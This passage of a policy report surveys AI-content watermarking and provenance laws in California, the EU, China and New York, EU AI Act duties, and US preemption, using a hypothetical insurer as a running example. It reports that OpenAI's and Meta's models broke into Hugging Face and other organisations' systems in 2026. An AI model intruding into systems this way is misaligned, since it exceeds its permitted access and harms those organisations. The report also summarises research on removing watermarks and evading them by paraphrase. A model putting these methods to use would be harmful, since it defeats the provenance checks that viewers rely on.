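| A slogan | 20 | 14 | About 1 in 17 |

At a false alarm rate of one in 350, a platform that checked a million human-written posts would wrongly flag nearly 3,000. In a later study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people thoroughly rewrite watermarked text. Detecting the watermark then took about 800 tokens on average, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, and few advertisements are that long.

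Image watermarking hides a signal in the pixels. One neural network makes faint changes across the whole picture, and another is trained to detect them. Developers can train both networks on cropped and compressed copies, so the watermark often survives edits that remove metadata.

A watermark protects well against a careless designer but poorly against a forger who deliberately tries to remove it. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues (2023) added noise to marked images and had a generative model reconstruct them, which removed 93% to 99% of the marks made with RivaGAN, a strong watermarking method. The older attacks they compared removed no more than 3%. Kassis and Hengartner (2024) tested a more general attack in *UnMarker*, after which the most resistant watermark they tried was detectable in only 43% of images.

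Users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Google's Gemini about equally in a comparison of nearly 20 million answers (Dathathri et al., 2024), although some writers worry that watermarks make text worse. Experts have rejected that claim, and Anthropic has since set out how it will mark Claude's text, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

The two techniques work best together. A watermark can carry an identifying number, and the signed record can be stored in an online database under that number. If the agency's software drops the metadata, a checker can read the number from the pixels and look up the record.

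### California's rules for developers

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024, with an effective date of January 1, 2026. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed that date to August 2, 2026, and added duties for platforms and device makers. The act had been in effect for eight weeks when SB 1000 rewrote much of it, effective immediately on September 30.

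The original act covered only developers whose generators had more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed this threshold. The act now covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that the public can use in California.

According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), these developers must put a hidden mark, called a latent disclosure, in every image, video or audio clip their system creates or substantially alters. The mark must contain the developer's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Developers must also offer a free tool for checking files for the mark. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

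The act requires a mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which signed metadata alone is not. The mark must also work with widely recognised industry standards, which a company's private watermark may not do. A watermark that leads to a C2PA record comes closest to meeting both conditions. A developer that falls short can argue that the act requires only what is technically feasible.

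SB 1000 also dropped the duty to offer users a visible label. In its findings, the legislature worried that visible and hidden information might conflict and damage trust. But a viewer who doesn't know about the checking tool now learns nothing from the hidden mark. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls a similar problem in Europe "Machine-Only Transparency".

With the user threshold removed, the insurer itself seems to be a covered developer, because its programmers coded a chatbot that the public can use in California. The chatbot writes only text, which needs no hidden mark, but the act, read literally, still requires the insurer to offer a tool for checking whether the chatbot made a given image. A court would probably avoid that odd result, but the lawyer should raise the question now. If the insurer gives the chatbot a voice, it will have to mark the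 audio.

This act doesn't require the insurer to tell customers that a machine wrote the answer. An older California law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. The insurer can avoid breaking that law by putting a plain notice at the top of the chat window that the customer is talking to a bot.

### What developers must pass on to customers

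SB 942 originally used contracts to protect the mark. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers had to require companies that licensed their systems to keep the marking function. If a developer learned that a company had removed it, the developer had to revoke that company's licence.

SB 1000 replaced this with notices and deadlines. The developer must tell licensees about their obligations when it grants the licence. If it later learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. A licensee that receives a warning has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. If the licensee doesn't comply, the developer must report it to the attorney general.

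This is fairer to a customer that broke the marking function by accident, since a revoked licence could shut down its whole product. But SB 1000 expressly exempts developers from monitoring licensees, so an integrator that quietly turns off the mark may never get a warning. The duties also concern changes to the generator, so they don't cover a designer who strips the mark from one finished picture.

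### Platforms, model hosts and cameras

From January 1, 2027, large platforms will have to check the content they distribute for provenance data, show users whether the data identifies the content as generated, and let users inspect the data. These duties apply to platforms with more than two million monthly users that are social media, file-sharing or mass messaging services or stand-alone search engines. AB 2713, in the version published by CalMatters (2026), also requires these platforms, where technically feasible, not to knowingly remove the data.

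The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the September laws as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark". AB 2713, which seems to be the law behind that phrase, is much narrower. It binds only large platforms and excuses them from acting on data that isn't compatible with a widely adopted standard. If a picture has lost its C2PA record and keeps only a developer's private watermark, the platform may have no duty to look for that watermark.

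Also from January 1, websites that offer models for download must stop knowingly offering systems that don't add the required marks. From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must build hidden provenance marks into new devices and turn them on by default, as far as feasible.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which make generators, and deployers, which use them. Providers must mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect the marking. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, which the Act defines as images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. They must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

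The duties began on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended several deadlines in the Act, extended the marking deadline to December 2 for generators already on the market, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The marking duty now covers both old and new generators. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Content published before the rules applied needs no label, as FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, points out.

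The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code published in June, explains how to comply. It has a section for providers on marking and detection, and a section for deployers on the design and placement of labels, with an optional EU icon in three variants. It says that enforcement for companies that sign will focus on whether they follow the code.

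The European marking rules broadly match California's for pictures but not for text, which California leaves out, although the experts who led the work on marking called the European rules "aligned with" California's in a statement quoted in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. Even in Europe, the Commission's final guidelines exempt short outputs, translations and source code from the marking duty, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The exemption for short outputs makes sense because a statistical test proves almost nothing on text as short as a slogan.

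### China's labelling measures

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since September 1, 2025. They require hidden labels in a file's metadata and visible labels on content that could confuse or mislead the public. Users who publish generated content must declare it. A provider can supply a copy without the visible label if a user asks for one, but it must first explain that the duty to label passes to the user, and it must keep a record for at least six months.

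Chinese platforms have to do more than American ones will. If a platform finds the hidden label, it must tell viewers that the content is generated. If it finds no label but the user has declared the content as generated, it must say that the content may be generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected of being generated. Such after-the-fact detection makes mistakes, and a photographer whose real picture is marked as suspected may struggle to prove the platform wrong.

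The measures also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, or from supplying tools to do so. California has no such general ban. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, reports that an earlier bill, AB 3211, included one but failed in the legislature.

| Rule | Who must comply | Status on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California: hidden marks and a checking tool | Developers of public generators | In force since August 2; no user threshold since September 30 |
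| California: detecting and showing provenance | Large platforms | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| California: no unmarked systems for download | Model-hosting sites | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| California: marks in new recording devices | Device makers | Starts January 1, 2028 |
| EU: machine-readable marks | Providers | In force, including for older systems since December 2 |
| EU: visible labels on deepfakes and some text | Deployers | In force since August 2 |
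| China: visible and hidden labels | Providers, platforms and users | In force since September 1, 2025 |

### The lighthouse from generator to viewer

Suppose the marketing team generates the lighthouse picture on December 7, 2026, for a campaign in California. The generator's developer must put a hidden mark in the image, but nobody has to mark the two paragraphs of copy.

The designer then crops the picture, warms the colours, and adds a logo and a stock photograph. California's act doesn't require the designer or the insurer to preserve the mark. If the designer's editing software ignores C2PA, the signed record may vanish when the designer saves the file, though a watermark in the pixels will probably survive. Cropping and colour changes count as "minor modification", so they wouldn't require a new mark even if an AI tool made them. If the designer uses a generative tool to paint in a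 fishing boat, that tool's developer must mark the altered picture.

An advertising agency exports the file in twelve sizes and sends them out. It has no duty under the California act to keep the mark either, and its export software can easily remove whatever metadata remains. The insurer can fix this with a sentence in the agency's contract that requires the agency to preserve provenance data and test a sample of the exported files.

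In December, a large social media platform may strip the C2PA record and show viewers nothing. From January 1, it can't knowingly strip the record and must show viewers what the record contains, but it can only show information that has reached it. This duty doesn't cover the insurer's own website or an ordinary newspaper's. A viewer who posts a screenshot elsewhere breaks no marking rule.

The picture doesn't need a visible label in California and wouldn't need one in Germany, because nobody would mistake a watercolour for a photograph of a real event. A photorealistic image of a real lighthouse collapsing in a storm could be a deepfake under EU law, and the insurer would then have to label it. Reed Smith reports that the guidelines also call for proportionate measures to keep such labels visible further along the distribution chain, including contract terms with distribution partners.

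Now suppose the designer adds an AI-generated homeowner to an advertisement. New York has required advertisements to conspicuously disclose such "synthetic performers" since June 9, with fines of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. The law also covers out-of-state advertisers if their advertisements reach New York audiences, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The law firm Greenspoon Marder says it applies only if the advertiser has actual knowledge that the performer is synthetic, and the insurer's own designer would know.

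California has passed a similar law, SB 1050. It has no urgency clause, and most laws without one take effect the following January 1, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy (2026). The law covers performers who appear prominently, for example by illustrating the product in the foreground or voicing the message, and suggests the wording "no human performer is depicted" (CalMatters, 2026). Unlike New York's law, it also covers audio-only advertisements, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). A radio advertisement with an invented voice that sounds like a clone of a real one would therefore need a disclosure in California but not in New York.

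### Whether labels reach viewers and what they do

Platforms often failed to label AI-generated content before any American law required them to. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* made a video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches a C2PA record, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and they had to open the description to find it. That test used only one video, but the publication Indicator ran a larger one that year with about 500 generated images and videos on several big platforms, and found that only about 30% were labeled. Repeating both tests after January 1 would be a simple way to find out whether California's platform rules work.

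When a label appears, people treat it as a warning about quality or honesty. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two preregistered experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made participants rate it less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. The experiments tested headlines rather than advertisements, but an insurer that labels an accurate leaflet could reasonably expect to lose some trust.

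Labels can also change how people judge unlabeled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) tested fact-checkers' warnings with 5,271 participants and found that warnings on some false headlines made people rate the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. If AI labels have the same effect, labeling only some fakes could make the rest more convincing. In the paper's second experiment, with 1,568 participants, the effect disappeared when some true headlines were marked as verified.

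### Whether marking works if dishonest people skip it

An obvious objection to marking is that it burdens honest people and misses those it is meant to catch. A fraudster can download a model, delete the code that adds the mark, and make a fake video of an insurer's chief executive announcing that it has stopped paying claims. California's rule for hosting sites may make unmarked models a little harder to find, but it does not affect copies people have already downloaded. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) argues similarly that Europe's transparency rules can help but cannot deal with threats such as foreign interference on their own.

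This is right about determined fraudsters, but many misleading pictures come from people who use a popular app and never think about the mark. Marking the output of the largest generators makes those people's pictures identifiable as generated, unless the file loses its mark before it reaches viewers.

Provenance still helps honest companies prove where their own content came from. If the insurer signs every official video, a journalist who receives the fake can see that it lacks the insurer's signature. This works only if the insurer signs consistently, because otherwise an unsigned video could still be official.

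The insurer's claims department has the same problem as a recipient, when customers send photographs of damaged cars. Suppose 2% of the photographs are fakes and no fake carries a valid camera signature. If 10% of genuine photographs are signed, an unsigned one has about a 2.2% chance of being fake, so the missing signature is almost no evidence of fakery. If 95% of genuine photographs are signed, the chance rises to 29%. That would justify a closer look but not a refusal, since most unsigned photographs would still be genuine. A fraudster could also get a valid signature on a fake by displaying it on a screen and photographing it with a signing camera.

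Signatures become more useful as their use spreads among honest people. California's device rule should help, but it covers only devices that manufacturers first produce for sale in the state from 2028, and people keep their phones for years.

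## One law or several: how the EU and others combine the two concerns

The insurer's lawyer had to read one statute for the developer behind the hiring tool, another for the tool itself and several more for the lighthouse picture. The European Union put most of its equivalent rules into one law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act regulates how companies train the most capable models and how employers use software to choose between applicants. It is the main attempt to cover both catastrophic risk and everyday harm in a single statute.

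### What triggers duties under the AI Act

The Act bans a few practices, with narrow exceptions, such as using software to read employees' emotions at work. Most of its other requirements depend on what a system is for or how capable the underlying model is.

A system is high-risk if its purpose appears on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Some safety components of products such as medical devices are high-risk too. The list covers the insurer's hiring tool but not its customer chatbot or software that prices home and car policies. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. An employer that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six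 months and tell applicants about it.

The rules for general-purpose AI models apply however the model is used. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, images or video. Every provider of such a model has the documentation and copyright duties described earlier, with some exemptions for open-source models.

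The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk. As the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, which found three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between the two thresholds. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no reporting duties in California but all of them in Europe. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, partly based on how many businesses use it, and can change the threshold without new legislation. These powers deal with cheaper training much better than California's yearly recommendation to its legislature does.

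Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as the compliance vendor RiskTemplate (2026) points out. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

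The EU AI Act probably leaves hiring bias to its rules on high-risk uses. The definition of "systemic risk" in the European Commission's *Article 3* could in principle include such bias, because it covers harm to fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. But the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can also mark down older applicants.

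### The code of practice and who signed it

The Act describes the duties of model providers in broad terms, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice with the details. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

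The safety chapter always requires signatories to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Only manipulation lacks a close counterpart in SB 53. Signatories must also consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

Outside evaluation was the most disputed part of the code. According to CSIS, industry complained that it went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the drafting on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider can't find qualified ones. Among the American frontier safety laws, only Illinois's, with its yearly audit, comes close to this requirement.

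The Commission announced 26 signatories to the code in August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026, its list showed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which had called the copyright provisions an overreach, signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign any of the code, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that it created "legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

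xAI's choice reproduces the American division inside a European instrument. The company accepted detailed commitments on catastrophic risk but rejected those on copyright and documentation, which matter more to the insurer.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider that doesn't follow the code or a European standard must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. Signing mainly makes it easier to show compliance. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, the code doesn't create a legal presumption that signatories comply.

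### Serious incidents and catastrophes

The European counterpart to the American concept of catastrophic risk is systemic risk, because both terms cover what a developer must plan for. The EU's definition of a serious incident is often compared with catastrophic risk, but it covers what a company must report, like California's definition of a critical safety incident.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
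| Risk to manage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Large-scale effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, with no minimum figure |
| Event to report | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm | An incident that directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of law protecting fundamental rights |
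| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Providers of models with systemic risk and, later, suppliers of high-risk systems |
| Usual deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In the EU, a single user's suicide after encouragement from a chatbot is a serious incident if the chatbot contributed to the death. A general chatbot is not a high-risk system, so the duty to report the death would come from the rules on systemic risk, and the code gives signatories ten days to do so. Rules written largely with catastrophes in mind would thus require companies to tell a regulator about a single death. SB 53 would require this only if "loss of control" were read broadly.

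### A hiring tool in Cologne and a break-in

Suppose the insurer opens an office in Cologne, and its hiring tool marks down applicants over fifty there. SB 53 would not require anyone to report this. EU law forbids age discrimination in hiring, so unlawful bias would breach an obligation that protects a fundamental right, even if it affected only one vacancy. Mondaq's account of the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of a reportable event.

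Once the high-risk rules apply, the vendor will have to report the bias to the German authorities as soon as it finds a likely link to the tool, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. Those authorities must then inform the public bodies that enforce equality law. If the insurer notices the bias first, it has to tell the vendor. The law firm Freshfields says the draft guidance would require the insurer to make the report itself if the vendor didn't answer within 24 hours.

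The reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of the incident, so a vendor that never compares scores by age might never have to report. But a vendor would find it harder to remain unaware under the Act than under Colorado's law, because the Act requires it to examine its data for bias and monitor the tool in use. The model's developer must also report serious incidents if its model poses systemic risk, though it will rarely hear about the applicants.

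In the other case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and California's emergency office said the break-in did not meet its threshold. In the EU, the code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of the listed harms. CSIS includes the code's item on cybersecurity breaches in the EU's definition. The break-in could qualify as a breach of data protection law if the models exposed people's personal data, but breaking in is not enough by itself.

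OpenAI signed the code, so it would struggle to argue that it had nothing to report. Meta, whose models also entered other organisations' systems, did not sign, so it has only the Act's vaguer duty to report "without undue delay" and could more easily argue that its incident didn't qualify.

Either company might also argue that a model it was still testing was not yet on the market, since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before release. The Commission would probably reject this argument, because its guidelines apply the safety duties throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. SB 53 avoids much of the problem by explicitly requiring large developers to assess the risks of internal use.

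### How the Digital Omnibus split the timetable

The EU addresses both concerns in one act, but companies now have to comply with the two parts at very different times. The Commission proposed a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on November 19, 2025, and they took effect on July 27, 2026.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
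| Commission's enforcement of those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The European Union's amending regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. Standards specify how a vendor can carry out a broadly worded duty, for instance which tests to run. Without them, vendors would have had to guess, which, according to the regulation, would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the original date.

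This is a fair reason to postpone the technical requirements, but a weaker reason to postpone simple ones. For example, an employer doesn't need a European standard to tell applicants that it is using a scoring tool.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause on the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They got a shorter delay for high-risk systems and none for models. The Commission had first proposed to start the high-risk duties once standards and other support were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the fixed dates adopted instead give companies more certainty but apply whether or not the standards exist. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will again have reason to complain that the duties apply before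 the standards are ready.

In November 2025 more than 120 civil society organisations, including the network European Digital Rights, called the Commission's wider package, which also covered privacy law, the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. "Rollback" is a strong word for a 16-month delay, but the amendments also benefit vendors that start selling before the high-risk duties begin. A high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. The hiring vendor could start selling in Germany in November 2027 and keep selling the same tool to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

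A tool built on a rented model may not keep the exemption for long, because developers often replace their models. The exemption then depends on whether a new model counts as a significant change in the tool's design, and the vendor has a reason to say that it doesn't.

The Omnibus weakened some protections against everyday harm but added others. Since December 2 the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including systems whose makers fail to take reasonable precautions against it. The amendments also let deployers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias when other data isn't sufficient. This would help the insurer test for bias against disabled applicants. It doesn't need the permission to compare scores by age, because EU law doesn't treat age as sensitive data.

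### South Korea's combined act

South Korea has also put both concerns in one statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the act as evidence that risk-based regulation has become a global norm. A decree under the act sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the same as California's. Developers of models that exceed the threshold and meet the decree's other conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the science ministry. When the act took effect, officials said that no existing model met all the conditions.

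The act also lists high-impact uses, including hiring and lending, for which companies must manage risks, explain results where technically possible and provide human oversight. These duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. An employer that only uses a vendor's hiring tool seems to count as a "user", so the vendor would have these duties and the employer would have few or none. Fines go up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. South Korea's act has much the same structure as the EU's but puts far less pressure on either kind of company.

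### The United Kingdom's existing regulators

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Since 2023 its governments have asked existing regulators to apply shared principles, such as fairness and transparency, in their own fields. If the insurer opened a London office, the Information Commissioner's Office would supervise its use of applicants' data, the Equality and Human Rights Commission could act on discrimination, and the Financial Conduct Authority would be concerned with what the chatbot told customers.

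A separate government body, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot block a release. When the government gave the institute that name in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias. The UK has separated the two concerns even more explicitly than California has, but it has no statute for either.

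A rejected applicant in London still has considerable protection. The Equality Act 2010 allows claims over practices that put older people at an unjustified disadvantage. Data protection law also lets people demand human intervention when a company makes a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement. That right should cover an applicant whose score is so low that no recruiter opens the file.

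The applicant in Cologne has similar rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. That reasoning fits a hiring score with a cut-off very well. An applicant in Germany who wants to challenge a rejection this month would rely on privacy and discrimination law, because the AI Act's rules on hiring won't apply for another year.

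### What combining changes for a deployer

A combined law is most useful where the responsibilities of suppliers and deployers meet. For example, a recruiter at the insurer might rank applicants with a general chatbot, which Colorado's law may not cover. Under the AI Act, a company that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider and take on all the supplier's duties. From December 2027, the insurer could therefore have to set up a full risk management system because one recruiter took a shortcut. That is harsh, but it gives the insurer a clear reason to forbid the practice.

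Enforcement remains divided between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models and also supervises many of the systems that a model's developer builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other systems and their deployers. If the hiring tool is biased in Cologne, a German authority will deal with the vendor and the insurer. Only the AI Office can act against the model's developer, so the insurer could still receive two different explanations of the same fault.

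The Act also doesn't specify how much bias or error is acceptable. Levy and Perl complain that no major framework does, and cite a legal scholar's criticism that providers largely certify their own compliance. They propose that a regulator set a maximum probability of failure. Statistical tests would then estimate an upper limit on a system's actual failure rate without access to its inner workings. A numerical limit would help a buyer that can't inspect the model. But their method measures how often small random changes to an input alter the answer, so a tool could pass while consistently giving older applicants lower scores.

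The Act also does not give a rejected applicant compensation or settle who owns a generated advertisement. The insurer would still need a lawyer who knew German employment law, copyright and contracts.

The political effect of combining the two concerns is less clear. Legislators in the EU and Colorado delayed broad duties for tools such as hiring software, while rules for the largest model developers went ahead in the EU and California. This happened both where one statute covers the two concerns and where separate statutes do, so the bills' structure is probably not the reason. A likelier explanation is that rules for models affect a few wealthy companies that already do much of what the law asks, whereas rules for hiring tools affect thousands of vendors and employers that have none of the required work in place.

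Still, the EU postponed its main high-risk duties but kept most of their substance, while Colorado delayed its law and then repealed the duty to look for bias. Being part of a larger statute may have protected the European duties, since legislators could delay one chapter without renegotiating the rest. Two examples are weak evidence for this, and the EU amends its laws slowly in any case. If the insurer signs a three-year contract for the hiring tool today, the contract will still be running on December 2, 2027, so it should require the vendor to meet the high-risk rules by then.

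## What federal preemption would do to each concern

A three-year contract for the hiring tool also has to allow for the possibility that Congress could override some of the state rules before the contract ends. As of December 6, 2026, Congress has not passed such a law. The proposals differ widely, but the leading bills would replace the states' frontier safety laws and leave most rules on hiring tools in place.

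### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can write the override into a statute, which is called express preemption. Courts can also infer preemption, for instance when a company can't obey both laws, when the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state regulation. A federal agency can preempt state law through its rules, but only within the powers Congress has given it.

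A president can't preempt state law alone. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts set aside their own procedural rules to comply with an international court's judgment. An executive order can direct the Justice Department to sue a state, or direct agencies to put conditions on grants where Congress allows it. A state may give way under that pressure, but until it does, or a court or Congress intervenes, its law remains in force and the insurer has to obey it.

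Congress's power to preempt state law is also limited. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states authorising sports betting, because Congress can regulate people and companies but can't give orders to state legislatures. A preemption clause therefore has to work as a rule for private parties. A clause that comes with federal duties for AI developers easily meets this requirement. A bare ban on state AI laws is easier to challenge, though a court might read it as giving companies a right to build AI free of state regulation.

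The wording can also determine whether injured people may sue. The federal statute on medical devices bars states from adding their own "requirements", and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Court read that word to include the duties behind negligence claims, so a patient couldn't sue over the design of a device that federal regulators had approved. The federal boat safety statute displaces only a state "law or regulation", so in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) a widower could still sue over an engine without a propeller guard.

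### From the moratorium to the White House framework

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. It exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else. The ban would have blocked Colorado's original AI Act, California's laws on training data and hidden marks, and SB 53 once California passed it. The bill included no federal rules to replace them.

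Senators made the ban a condition of federal funding and then negotiated a five-year version, but on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The ban was so broad that it had united opponents with little else in common, including child safety groups, musicians and people worried about catastrophic risk. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating similar language again by November. Congress left it out of that year's defence bill.

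Trump then signed the December 2025 executive order. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose part of the money left over from a $42 billion broadband programme.

The order also assigned two federal agencies work that might preempt state law without Congress. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard, which would mainly threaten laws like SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission was to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI systems alter truthful answers, a theory aimed at discrimination laws like Colorado's. Neither route looks strong, because the communications statutes concern networks rather than AI models, and a policy statement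 only gives an agency's view of the law.

The White House framework of March 2026 was a request to Congress, so it displaced nothing either. It proposed that states should not be able to:

- regulate the development of AI;
- unduly burden the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it;
- penalise developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully.

States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, along with rules for their own use of AI. The White House considered training on copyrighted works lawful but wanted the courts to decide. It also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator.

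The proposal on lawful uses matters most to the insurer. An employer can usually reject an applicant without giving a reason, so a Colorado rule that requires an explanation only when software was involved arguably burdens a lawful use of AI. Colorado would argue that a notice is not an undue burden. If Congress enacted the framework's wording, courts would need years to decide which state rules on hiring tools were preempted.

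### *xAI v. Weiser*

The Colorado case shows how much a lawsuit can achieve without preemption. In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block the original AI Act before it took effect. xAI argued that the Act was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado, and violated free speech by pushing developers to make their models' answers fit the state's idea of fairness.

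The Justice Department joined the case later that month, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law. It argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Act required companies to prevent unequal outcomes between groups but exempted uses of AI meant to increase diversity. The department said these provisions in Colorado's law pressed companies to treat people differently by race and sex.

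None of these is a preemption argument, because there was no federal AI statute for Colorado's law to conflict with. The claim about business outside Colorado was also difficult to make after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states would bear most of the cost.

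The equal protection argument was more serious, but no court ruled on it. Weiser agreed not to enforce the Act while the case was pending, and within weeks the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189. Colorado had already postponed the Act and was under heavy pressure from business, so the lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the change. Still, the lawsuit ruled out enforcement in the summer of 2026, and a rejected applicant in Denver has no rights under either law until January 1.

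The new law is harder to challenge on the same grounds because it mostly requires notices, corrections and human review, rather than imposing a duty to prevent unequal outcomes. Courts usually allow states to require plain factual disclosures from businesses. In a separate suit, for instance, xAI has so far failed to get California's training data law suspended.

### The bills pending in Congress

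Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress. The most developed proposal on preemption is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June. It would have replaced the three states' frontier safety laws with national duties and barred states from regulating model development for three years.

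The draft would have left most everyday harm to the states. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), states could still have regulated what happens once a company deploys a model, including products that incorporate it. Product liability, civil rights, copyright and privacy law would also have continued to apply. But the draft would have preempted California's training data summaries, on the grounds that they burden startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. It would also have preempted part of California's watermarking law, leaving a federal agency to write voluntary standards.

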